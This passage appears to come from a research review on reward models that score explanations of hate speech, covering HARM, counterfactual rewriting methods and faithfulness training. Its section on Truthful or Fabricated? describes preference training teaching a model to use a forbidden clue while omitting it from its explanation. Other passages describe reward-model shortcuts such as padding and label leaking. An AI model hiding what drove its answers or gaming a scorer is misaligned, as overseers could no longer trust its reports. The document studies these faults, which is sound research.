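**Length.** Tier 3 explanations are shorter on average than Tier 1 explanations for all four writing models, so a rule that always prefers the shorter text might do quite well. The table compares the difference in length with HARM's average accuracy over the tier comparisons:

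| Writing model | Words, Tier 1 | Words, Tier 3 | Change | HARM, offensive posts | HARM, non-offensive posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 161 | 124 | −23% | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Phi | 103 | 79 | −23% | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Qwen | 68 | 61 | −10% | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Gemma | 144 | 136 | −6% | 0.75 | 0.82 |

If HARM mainly rewarded short texts, it should do best on Falcon's and Phi's explanations. But it does as well on Qwen's as on Phi's, and it does worst on Falcon's when the posts are offensive. In one printed example, a joke about getting into Harvard after working in a coal mine, HARM also scored the Tier 3 explanation highest by a wide margin, even though that explanation has about 200 words and the other two have about 130 and 110.

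Length is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, but four averages can't rule it out. The results table should include the "prefer shorter" rule next to ArmoRM and report HARM's accuracy separately for pairs where the higher-tier text is longer.

The adjusted score may reward any stereotype, even a wrong one. This is the most serious possibility because the Tier 3 prompt always supplies a stereotype for an offensive post. The training data don't deliberately pair a correct stereotype with an equally specific wrong one, so HARM could get most of the training pairs right by rewarding any explanation that names a group and a belief about it.

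To test this, a researcher can replace the stereotype in each Tier 3 explanation with one from another post about the same group, checking that the new stereotype doesn't fit the post. For the paracetamol joke, "Black people do not work" might become "Black people are not intelligent". HARM should score the original explanation higher. With 200 such pairs, the margin of error is at most seven percentage points, so if HARM scores the original higher in only about 50% of pairs, that would be strong evidence that it doesn't check whether the stereotype is the right one. An easier test is to swap in a stereotype about a different group, and a scorer that fails this test is of little use for moderation.

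### A second data set

Vecchi and colleagues also tested HARM on Civil Comments, a Google data set of online comments rated numerically for toxicity, insults, threats and similar categories. For each comment rated at least 0.75 in a category, they randomly picked another with a correspondingly low rating. Falcon generated two explanations of each comment, one from the text alone and one from the text plus a statement such as that people consider it an insult. The data set has no notes on stereotypes, so this test has no Tier 3.

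The table gives the share of pairs in which each evaluator scored Tier 2 above Tier 1. The second column counts only the comments with high ratings, and an equal number of comments have low ratings.

| Category | Comments with high ratings | HARM | ArmoRM | LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,105 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.16 |
| Insult | 1,563 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Obscenity | 138 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
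| Identity attack | 60 | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Threat | 51 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Sexually explicit | 29 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| All | 3,946 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.15 |

Ties again count as errors in the judges' figures. HARM's advantage over ArmoRM is 13 points, compared with 11 for the same two tiers of SBIC-Explain, so the improvement isn't limited to the posts HARM was trained on. The advantage is largest for identity attacks, threats and sexually explicit comments. These categories are small, but the differences are too large to attribute to chance.

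The evidence supports the claim that HARM also gives higher scores to explanations written with the verdict when the comments are new, which is narrower than the paper's conclusion that its approach generalises effectively. Nobody ranked these explanations by hand, and on offensive SBIC posts people didn't prefer Tier 2 to Tier 1, so a higher score on this test could even mean less agreement with people.

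The experiment also can't rule out other explanations for HARM's results. A preference for certainty would produce the same pattern, and a preference for shorter texts might too, since Falcon's Tier 2 explanations were shorter than its Tier 1 explanations on SBIC. HARM's training data also included Falcon's explanations. A stronger test of transfer would use a writing model whose explanations weren't in that data and have people rank a few hundred of the pairs.

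### Reading the weights

HARM combines 19 named attributes, and their weights might show what it rewards. Vecchi and colleagues report high importance for HelpSteer's coherence, complexity and helpfulness, and low importance for overall quality, code style and UltraFeedback's helpfulness. Safety, correctness and truthfulness get more weight on offensive posts. They interpret this as a sign that HARM rewards accurate, context-sensitive reasoning and scores more cautiously when content is harmful.

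One of the prominent attributes is the complexity of computer code. ArmoRM learned to score this attribute from ratings of answers to programming questions, but it also assigns a code-complexity score to an explanation of a racist joke. It is unclear what this score measures outside programming. It could reflect technical vocabulary, long sentences or some property without an obvious name.

The paper argues that better explanations need more complex language, and nine of the ten readability formulas it applies rate Tier 3 as harder to read than Tier 1. But the differences are small. The Gunning fog index, which estimates the years of schooling a reader needs, rises only from 17.8 to 18.4. Most of these formulas count long words and long sentences, so words like "stereotype" and "discrimination" could account for the whole increase. If HARM rewards that kind of complexity, it will give a lower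 score to a plain explanation that the person who posted the joke could understand more easily. Rewriting 100 Tier 3 explanations in simpler words, without changing their claims, and scoring them again would show whether HARM does this.

The safety attribute is harder to interpret. A strong weight could mean that HARM rewards safe wording, as the researchers suggest, or that it penalises safe wording. A penalty is plausible because Tier 3 explanations repeat stereotypes. If they tend to get low safety scores, a negative weight would help HARM identify them. A researcher could test which interpretation is right by adding a gratuitous slur to some explanations. If HARM rewards safe wording, their scores should fall.

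The importance measure isn't enough to answer this because it averages each attribute's gate weight and scoring weight. If the average keeps the signs, a gate weight of 0.8 and a scoring weight of −0.6 give 0.1, the same as two weights of 0.1. If it ignores the signs, it doesn't show whether the attribute raises or lowers the score.

Even in a linear model, correlated attributes make the weights unstable. In ordinary linear regression, a correlation of 0.9 between two attributes makes the uncertainty in each weight about 2.3 times as large as it would be if they were uncorrelated, and a correlation of 0.99 makes it about seven times as large. HARM was trained on so many pairs that its weights may still be fairly stable, but a team that fits 19 weights to 400 pairs could get quite different weights from another 400 pairs.

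Fitting the model several times on different random samples of posts shows which weights keep their sign and rough size. Removing one attribute and refitting the model also helps. If accuracy hardly changes without code complexity, for example, the other attributes contain the same information, and the high weight on code complexity means little.

### Changing the text and rescoring it

Researchers can find out more directly what a scorer rewards by changing one property of a text and scoring it again. This works for any reward model because it requires only the model's scores, not its weights.

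Jiang and colleagues do this systematically with what they call contrastive explanations. They start with two answers to the same prompt and a list of 15 properties, such as clarity, correctness, harmlessness and verbosity. For each property, GPT-4o marks the relevant words in an answer, then rewrites the answer around those words, making the higher-scoring answer worse in that respect or the lower-scoring one better. The reward model scores the rewrite against the other original answer. The rewrite is a counterfactual if the model's preference flips and a semifactual if it doesn't. A semifactual is evidence that the property mattered less.

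The tests covered three small reward models and three collections of chat preferences. For pairs from the harmlessness data, the method found at least one flip in each direction 69% of the time, compared with 26% for the better of two simpler rewriting methods. For the much longer answers in HelpSteer2, it did so only 33% of the time. Without the instruction to keep edits near the marked words, the rewrites differed more from the originals, and the share of comparisons in the helpfulness data with at least one semifactual for each answer fell from 74% to 13%. In the remaining comparisons, every rewrite of at least one answer flipped the preference, so the flips couldn't show which properties mattered more for that answer.

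The share of rewrites that flip the preference, measured over many pairs, shows how sensitive a reward model is to each property. One of the three models had trained on the harmlessness data. When the researchers made its preferred answers worse, it was most sensitive to harmlessness and three related properties, while the other two models had different patterns. This is a useful check on the method because the right result was known in advance.

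The method can also distinguish reward models that make the same choice for different reasons. In one example, two models both preferred an answer that declined to give private details about a phone number's owner, so a pairwise accuracy test would have marked both correct. Making this answer less polite was enough to reverse the first model's preference. The second model reversed its preference only when a rewrite changed how the answer handled sensitive information or how informative it was.

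The rewrites also revealed an unexpected fault in some reward models, which gave higher scores to replies such as "What do you mean?" after GPT-4o inserted "the hell". In a follow-up test with 110 pairs, one small model scored the rude version higher in 75% of them, while a stronger model with 8 billion parameters did so in 15%.

Preference flips are a crude measure, however, because they depend on the initial gap between the two answers' scores. An edit that lowers the higher score by 0.5 flips the preference if the gap was 0.3, but not if it was 3. The change in score is more informative, as long as the original and edited answers respond to the same prompt.

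A fixed list of properties also can't reveal a preference that nobody thought to include. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to propose the properties. The model reads two answers and writes short descriptions of what the higher-scoring one does, such as "Provides a step-by-step explanation of the solution process." For each description, a second language model adds the property to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower its score. A description succeeds only if both scores move as predicted.

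The explainer first learned to imitate descriptions by GPT-4o. In a second stage, it trained on the results of the edits, with successful descriptions as the preferred outputs and unsuccessful ones as the rejected outputs. The table gives success rates for both edits together, with three descriptions for each of 300 new pairs:

| Reward model being explained | RewardExplainer | GPT-4o | Contrastive explanations |
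|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 48.4% | 35.6% | 21.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 41.4% | 35.0% | 23.1% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 42.9% | 38.1% | 19.2% |

These figures are for the version built on the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B. Before the second stage, its rates were 32.3%, 27.1% and 38.0%, no better than GPT-4o's, so the reward model's feedback produced the advantage. The comparison is somewhat unfair to contrastive explanations because GPT-4o picked three properties per pair from the fixed list, whereas Jiang and colleagues test all 15.

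Even in the best result, more than half of the descriptions are unconfirmed. If each edit moved the score up or down at random, a quarter of the descriptions would succeed. He and colleagues also asked an LLM judge to pick the answer that better matched each description. For FsfairX, the judge picked the higher-scoring answer 91.6% of the time. Most descriptions are therefore true of the preferred answer, but that doesn't make them the reason for its score. The same caution applies to HARM, because its preferred explanations usually name a stereotype.

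Some of the examples show that a reward model can favour a property of an answer regardless of whether the answer is right. RM-Mistral-7B scored two wrong answers to the equation 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, whose solution is v = −1. It gave a higher score to a long answer that worked through several steps to reach v = 24 than to a short one that gave v = 4. Adding steps to the short answer raised its score by 1.3, and removing them from the long one lowered its score by 3.6.

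The edits can also change more than the intended property. One prompt asks why cattle can fly, and the lower-scoring answer contradicts itself about whether they have wings. To test whether the reward model likes a direct answer at the start, the editor added "No—cattle cannot fly", and the score rose from 0.3 to 3.0. But the edit also supplied a clear, correct statement that the original lacked, so directness may not explain the increase. Two LLM judges gave the edits average scores above 9 out of 10 for changing only the intended property, but examples like this one are a good reason to have a person check some of the edits too.

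He and colleagues then used the method to find faults in RM-Mistral-7B. From 50 pairs, they identified six suspicious preferences, including those for padding, polished language and assertive wording. They inserted these properties into worse answers and trained the reward model to keep preferring the better ones. Its accuracy on a benchmark of such tricks rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so the targeted data added only 2.5 percentage points.

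Neither paper tests HARM, but the same kind of edit would work well for testing it. A researcher could take 100 Tier 3 explanations and make four versions of each: one with hedged wording, one with padding, one with a wrong stereotype and one with a gratuitous slur. Fidelity should fall clearly only in the version with the wrong stereotype. The slur should lower the score for a different reason, while hedging and padding should have little effect.

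HARM's small size makes its results easier to trace than those of an ordinary reward model. If a wrong stereotype barely changes any of the 19 attribute scores, HARM needs a new signal. If the attribute scores change in a consistent direction but HARM's score doesn't fall, the attributes contain the information and the weights are wrong. In that case, the training data should include pairs with a correct and a wrong stereotype, and a separate set of posts should be held back for the next test.

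## Using the score to select explanations and train models

Researchers can use a scorer to compare systems that write explanations, choose between several explanations of one post, or train a model to write new ones. The risk grows in that order. In a comparison, the scorer's errors distort the reported results. When it is used to choose explanations, its errors affect what readers see. In training, the model learns to write the kinds of explanations that the scorer overrates.

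Vecchi and colleagues tested HARM only as an evaluator of existing explanations. They didn't use it to choose which explanation to show or to train a model to write explanations, so their results don't measure how well it would work for either purpose.

### Comparing and choosing

Suppose a scorer agrees with people on 60% of pairs. If we use it to choose between two explanations for each of 100 posts, we get the better explanation for 60 posts and the worse one for 40. Choosing at random would get the better one for 50.

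The same scorer might be good enough to compare two systems, because it can score thousands of posts. If people prefer system A's explanation on 60% of posts and the scorer's mistakes are random, it will prefer A on

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

or 52% of posts. The lead has shrunk from 20 points to 4, but with more than about 2,400 posts it is larger than the margin of error.

The mistakes may not be random, however. Suppose the two systems are equally good, and the scorer matches people's rankings on 75% of the posts where A is better but only 45% of those where B is better. Its overall agreement with people is still 60%, yet it ranks A higher on 65% of posts. A researcher comparing systems therefore needs human rankings of pairs with one explanation from each system, to check that the scorer's errors don't favour either one.

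If she uses the scorer to choose between candidates, she should test it against human rankings of explanations that the same model wrote for the same post, since those are what it will have to compare. She should also test it with the number of candidates she plans to use. Suppose one explanation in 50 is wrong in a way that the scorer rates above everything else. The chance that at least one candidate is wrong in this way is 4% with two candidates, 28% with 16, and 73% with 64. A test on pairs would rarely reveal this fault, but a system that picks the highest-scoring of 64 would show readers a wrong explanation most of the time.

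### Why a fixed cut-off needs calibration

If a platform shows every explanation that scores above a fixed cut-off, instead of choosing between explanations, it may reject better explanations than some it shows. With HARM's published scores, a cut-off of 28 would reject Gemma's explanation of the computer joke (25.73), even though the explanation names the right stereotypes. It would accept Qwen's muddled explanation of the paracetamol joke (31.08), which claims that people of African descent are white.

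Like other scores learned from pairwise comparisons, HARM's aren't comparable between posts. One remedy is to set a separate cut-off for each kind of post. People mark several hundred explanations as acceptable or not, and the platform finds the score above which, say, 90% are acceptable. It then checks that cut-off on new posts.

Another remedy is to score a standard explanation of each post, such as "This post may be offensive", and subtract that score from the score of the explanation being evaluated. Any constant the scorer adds for that post then cancels out. But a positive difference shows only that the explanation scores higher than the standard one, which is easy if the standard explanation is vague.

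A cut-off on a named property, such as "identifies the correct group", is easier to check because the property means the same thing for every post. *HateXScore* turns some of its scores into yes-or-no verdicts, using the same cut-off for every explanation, and compares them with the verdicts of three experts in hate-speech moderation. The scorer may still be more lenient on some kinds of post than on others.

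### A stereotype in every post

Training a model with a scorer demands much more of the scorer than choosing among explanations does, because after many rounds of training the model writes texts unlike any that people ranked when they tested the scorer.

Imagine a scorer that adds 4 points when an explanation names a stereotype in an offensive post, and subtracts 1 point when it names one in a harmless post. If the probability that a post is offensive is p, naming a stereotype changes the expected score by

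4p − 1(1 − p) = 5p − 1

which is positive whenever p is above 0.2. A model trained on this score will learn to name a stereotype in a post that is 75% likely to be harmless. If the scorer has no penalty for harmless posts, the model will learn to name one in every post, including a post about painting a fence black. Its average score will rise throughout training, so the score can't reveal the fault.

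Explanations of hate speech may already be exaggerated before anyone trains on a score. In *Explain the Flag* (2026), annotators reviewed explanations from a system that used Claude and Llama models to detect hate speech, and some said the explanations exaggerated how toxic a text was. When the system misclassified a text, its explanation tended to include extra details to justify the decision. A scorer that rewards specific detail would make this worse.

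In *SMARTER*, Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé (2025) do not use a general scorer to train models that detect and explain toxic posts. They have a language model write explanations for both the correct and the incorrect label, and use these explanations for preference training. This discourages the trained model from calling every post toxic. But if the label alone determines which explanation counts as better, the training still rewards a correct label with a made-up reason.

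A team that uses a scorer for training needs people to rank the trained model's explanations against the original model's, on new posts and more than once during training. The team should also track how often the model names a stereotype in harmless posts, and how often it uses familiar shortcuts such as padding and assertive wording.

### When training rewards a false account

People ranking explanations can notice when one misreads the post, but not when it misrepresents how the model reached its decision. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) shows how preference training can encourage such misrepresentation.

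Llama 3.1 8B did two tasks in which a forbidden clue made the answer easier to find. In the first, Math Book, the model had to solve an algebra problem and explain its reasoning. The prompt included a few other problems, some solutions, including the one to the problem it had to solve, and the instruction "Do not use the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK." In the second, BiasQA, the model chose a male or female pronoun for a sentence that mentioned an occupation, such as toolmaker. The prompt told it not to rely on occupational stereotypes.

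To measure how much the model relied on the clue, the researchers replaced the solution with an unrelated one, or the occupation with a neutral word such as "person". Accuracy in Math Book fell from 74.8% to 56.7%. Yet with the solution present, only 1.6% of the explanations mentioned that the model used it.

The researchers then had a 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model score correct and incorrect answers to 200 of the problems. Correct answers that admitted using the solution scored lower than correct answers that didn't mention it. When the researchers removed the instruction, the admission no longer lowered the score. The reward model reasonably penalised visible violations, but neither it nor a human judge reading the same text could penalise hidden ones, because a copied answer can come with the same tidy algebra as one worked out from scratch.

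The model can therefore score well either by not using the clue or by using it and leaving it out of the explanation. When the same reward model picked the best of 16 responses, accuracy in Math Book rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while admissions fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. Part of that rise didn't come from using the solution, because accuracy also rose from 56.4% to 78.6% when the solution was missing. The effect of the clue is clearer in BiasQA, where the share of stereotyped answers rose from 56.7% to 72.4% with the occupation in the sentence, but only from 49.1% to 51.5% without it.

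Training had a similar effect. Ferreira and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of texts to make the preferred one more likely. From ten responses to each prompt, they paired the one the reward model scored highest with the one it scored lowest. They counted an explanation as unfaithful if it didn't mention the clue and the language model gave the clue's answer only when the clue was present. The share of unfaithful explanations rose from 13.7% to 20.8% in BiasQA and from 24.8% to 27.2% in Math Book.

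How much preference training reduces the faithfulness of explanations depends on the reward model. With a smaller Skywork model, the share of unfaithful explanations in BiasQA didn't rise (13.2%). A team that looks only at the scores can't tell whether explanations have become less faithful.

### Adding the cause to the reward model's input

The proposed remedy is to give the reward model evidence about what caused the answer. For each response, the researchers also had the model that wrote it answer the prompt without the clue. If the answer changed, they added a disclaimer, such as "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK," to the response before scoring it. The reward model needed no new training.

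They tried two rules. The simple rule adds the disclaimer whenever the two answers differ. The strict rule adds it only if the model gave the correct or stereotyped answer with the clue and a different one without it. Here are the results when the larger reward model picked the best of 16 responses:

| Reward model's input | Math Book, correct | Math Book, admits using the solution | BiasQA, stereotyped | BiasQA, admits using a stereotype |
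|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 93.6% | 1.7% | 72.4% | 30.3% |
| Text and disclaimer, simple rule | 92.3% | 2.2% | 65.7% | 30.3% |
| Text and disclaimer, strict rule | 87.5% | 1.8% | 57.5% | 29.0% |
| Text only, with the clue removed from the prompt | 78.6% | 0.0% | 51.5% | 8.1% |

The strict rule closes 41% of the gap between the top and bottom rows in Math Book and 71% in BiasQA, compared with 9% and 32% for the simple rule. The strict rule probably does better because a model's sampled answers vary by chance, so two answers can differ even when the clue had no influence. The strict rule filters out some of this noise, but it requires knowing which answer the clue points to.

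The columns for admissions hardly change. The disclaimer lowers the score of any response that depended on the clue, even one that admitted it, so this method mostly selects responses that didn't need the clue. A response that admits using the clue gains no advantage over one that hides it. The method suits a task where using the clue is forbidden, but an auditor wants an explanation that admits the classifier's fault to score higher than one that hides it.

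After DPO training with the larger reward model, the unfaithful share in BiasQA fell from 20.8% without a disclaimer to 10.7% with the simple rule and 12.3% with the strict one. In Math Book, the strict rule lowered it from 27.2% to 23.6%, but the simple rule raised it slightly, to 28.3%. Across both reward models and two ways of generating answers, the disclaimers lowered the unfaithful share in 14 of 16 comparisons. Adding the disclaimer to every response had little effect, so the benefit came from selecting which responses received it.

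The method works only for a clue that someone has thought of and can remove. Replacing "black" with "blue" in the computer joke could show that a classifier relied on that word, but not that it relied on a clue nobody suspected, such as the length of the post. The improvement may also be narrow. When the researchers gave the models trained on Math Book 300 questions about software, the strict rule reduced reliance on the solutions in three of four comparisons, mostly by about two percentage points.

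*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that no current approach reliably improves faithfulness under more comprehensive measures.

### Rewarding consistency with the prediction

Another approach is to replace the general preference score with a reward for a property that the researcher can measure. Zhao and Daumé (2025), in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, reward explanations that support the model's prediction more than they support the opposite one. In their example, GPT-4 wrote one explanation for why a hotel review is genuine and another for why it is fake. Both cite the review's very positive language, so that language can't explain why the model chose one answer over the other.

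Their measure, called PEX, is the change in the model's log-odds after it reads the explanation:

PEX = log [P(a | q, e) / P(not a | q, e)] − log [P(a | q) / P(not a | q)]

Here q is the question with the review, a is the model's prediction and e is the explanation. Suppose a model gives an 80% probability that a review is fake, so the odds are 4 to 1. If adding the explanation to the prompt lowers the probability to 60%, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and PEX is log 1.5 − log 4, or −0.98. The model still predicts "fake", but its explanation counts as evidence against that prediction. If the probability rises to 97% instead, PEX is 2.1, just above the 2 that the researchers treat as consistent.

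The paper tests three language models, each fine-tuned to detect fake hotel and product reviews. PEX was below zero for 61.7% of the explanations from Yi-1.5, 75.4% of those from Llama-2 and 85.6% of those from Mistral. The paper's summary figure of 62% is therefore for the best of the three models.

For training, Zhao and Daumé sampled 80 explanations of each prediction and used those with the highest and lowest PEX as the preferred and rejected texts for DPO. Average PEX rose by 1.8 to 6.6 points. They also report the gains as percentages, from 43.1% to 292.3%, but these depend on how close the starting average was to zero. Mistral's average on the hotel reviews was still negative after training.

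To check whether the explanations had also become more faithful, they trained a second model to imitate the first from 10 or 20 examples with explanations, then tested it on new reviews without explanations. If the explanations reveal how the first model decides, they should help the second model imitate it. The second model's F1 score was 1.5 to 9.7 points higher with explanations from the DPO-trained models than with explanations from the same models before DPO. The largest gain was for Yi-1.5 on product reviews, from 75.5 to 85.2.

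PEX can't detect when an explanation supports the prediction but isn't the reason for it. If a classifier flags the computer joke because of the word "black", an explanation about the two stereotypes could still raise the classifier's probability of "offensive" and get a high PEX. As *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) points out, a model may use one process to reach its prediction and another to write the explanation. An explanation that just repeats the verdict might also get a high score. PEX requires access to the model's probabilities, and Zhao and Daumé tested it only on choices between two labels.

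### Rewarding explanations that predict behaviour

In *Directly Optimizing Natural Language Explanations for Behavioral Faithfulness* (ICML 2026), Malladi and Srivastava train OPeX, an 8-billion-parameter model, to write explanations that predict what a classifier will do. The reward combines recoverability, which measures whether the explanation reproduces the classifier's predictions on examples already seen, and simulatability, which measures whether it predicts the classifier's decisions on new inputs. They train the model with GRPO, which samples several explanations at a time and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

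OPeX's explanations scored about 0.99 on recoverability and 0.85 on simulatability, higher than those written by GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B or people. In user studies, they improved people's classification accuracy by 15% over competent baselines. This kind of reward would favour "The classifier flags posts that contain the word 'black'" over an eloquent account of the stereotypes, because only the first implies that the post about the fence will be flagged.

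An explanation can match a classifier's behaviour without describing the process behind it. If every test post containing "black" also contains a second word that the classifier responds to, an explanation naming either word will predict equally well. The gap between 0.99 and 0.85 also shows that an explanation can fit the known examples almost perfectly and still fail on new ones.

A bigger worry is that the model doing the predicting may score well without using the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that stand in for people and try to predict a classifier's output. The test inputs included equal numbers of right and wrong classifier decisions, so always giving the true label would score 0.5. Given only the task description and class names, with no explanation, one model scored above 0.7 on several data sets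 because it already made many of the same mistakes as the classifier.

Explanations added little, and their content sometimes made no difference. For an occupation classifier, two methods both scored 0.712, even though one described the concept behind "dentist" with words such as "professor" and "faculty" and the other used "dentistry" and "teeth".

Hiding the class names behind labels such as "Class_0" created a different loophole. The best-scoring explanations simply named the predicted class, which revealed what the label stood for but nothing about how the classifier works. A model trained on such a reward could learn to leak labels in the same way. Poché and colleagues didn't test OPeX, and its user studies offer some protection, but anyone who trains on simulatability should include their label-naming baseline. More encouragingly, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that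 a model's explanations of its own answers consistently helped another model predict the first model's behaviour, even when the second model already had the original question and answer.

Neither PEX nor OPeX directly targets a model that names a stereotype in every post. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) use a reward that does penalise indiscriminate naming. They insert a word into a question and check whether the model's answer changes. For example, adding "secretly" to a sentence about someone finishing a colleague's report might change the inferred motive from helping to taking credit. The explanation earns a reward if it mentions an inserted word that changed the answer or omits one that didn't.

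The correlation between a word's influence and its mention rose from near zero to as much as 0.664, and reached 0.691 on a data set not used in training. But models trained on one kind of insertion improved little or not at all on another. The data also need to be balanced, because if only 10% of the insertions change the answer, an explanation that never mentions them gets the reward 90% of the time.

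### Quality and what to show

Even a faithful and accurate explanation may be unpleasant to read. To explain the computer joke, it has to state that the joke presents Black people as lazy, and a Black user who reported the post may not want to read that again. The designer can include this harm in the score or handle it with a separate rule about what to show. Here are three invented explanations with separate ratings for quality and safety:

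| Explanation | Quality | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the stereotype and adds a slur | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Names the stereotype without a slur | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| Vague | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.65 |

Averaging the two scores selects the vague explanation. If the system instead removes explanations with unnecessary slurs and then ranks the rest by quality, it selects the one that names the stereotype. The order matters because a system that ranked first and then blocked the top explanation would show nothing.

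Keeping quality separate also lets the platform show different texts to different readers. A moderator can get the full explanation, while the person who reported the post gets a shorter one with an option to read more. The platform can change what each reader sees without retraining the scorer, and researchers can still measure whether the explanations are accurate.

One reason to include safety in the score is that a separate display rule can fail, or another team can reuse the scorer without the rule. Another is that rewarding quality alone in training doesn't teach the model to produce the safer of two equally accurate explanations. The model may then write so many unacceptable explanations that the display rule blocks all of them. These risks matter most when nobody checks the text before readers see it.

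But the results from Ferreira and colleagues are a reason to avoid a broad safety penalty. Their reward model penalised admissions, and the easiest way to avoid the penalty was to leave them out. A penalty for mentioning stereotypes could likewise teach a model to omit them from its explanations even though they still influence its decisions.

When choosing between explanations, it is therefore better to apply the display rule first and then rank by quality alone. A safety penalty is worth including in training if it covers only wording the explanation doesn't need, such as a gratuitous slur, and if the team reports the penalty separately from quality.

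*Extractive Adversarial Networks* (2018), an early study of explanations for personal attacks online, notes that an explanation can direct a moderator to the objectionable part of a comment but may also make her overconfident in the model's decision. Having her judge the comment before she sees the explanation would reduce that risk, but the explanation would then save her less time.
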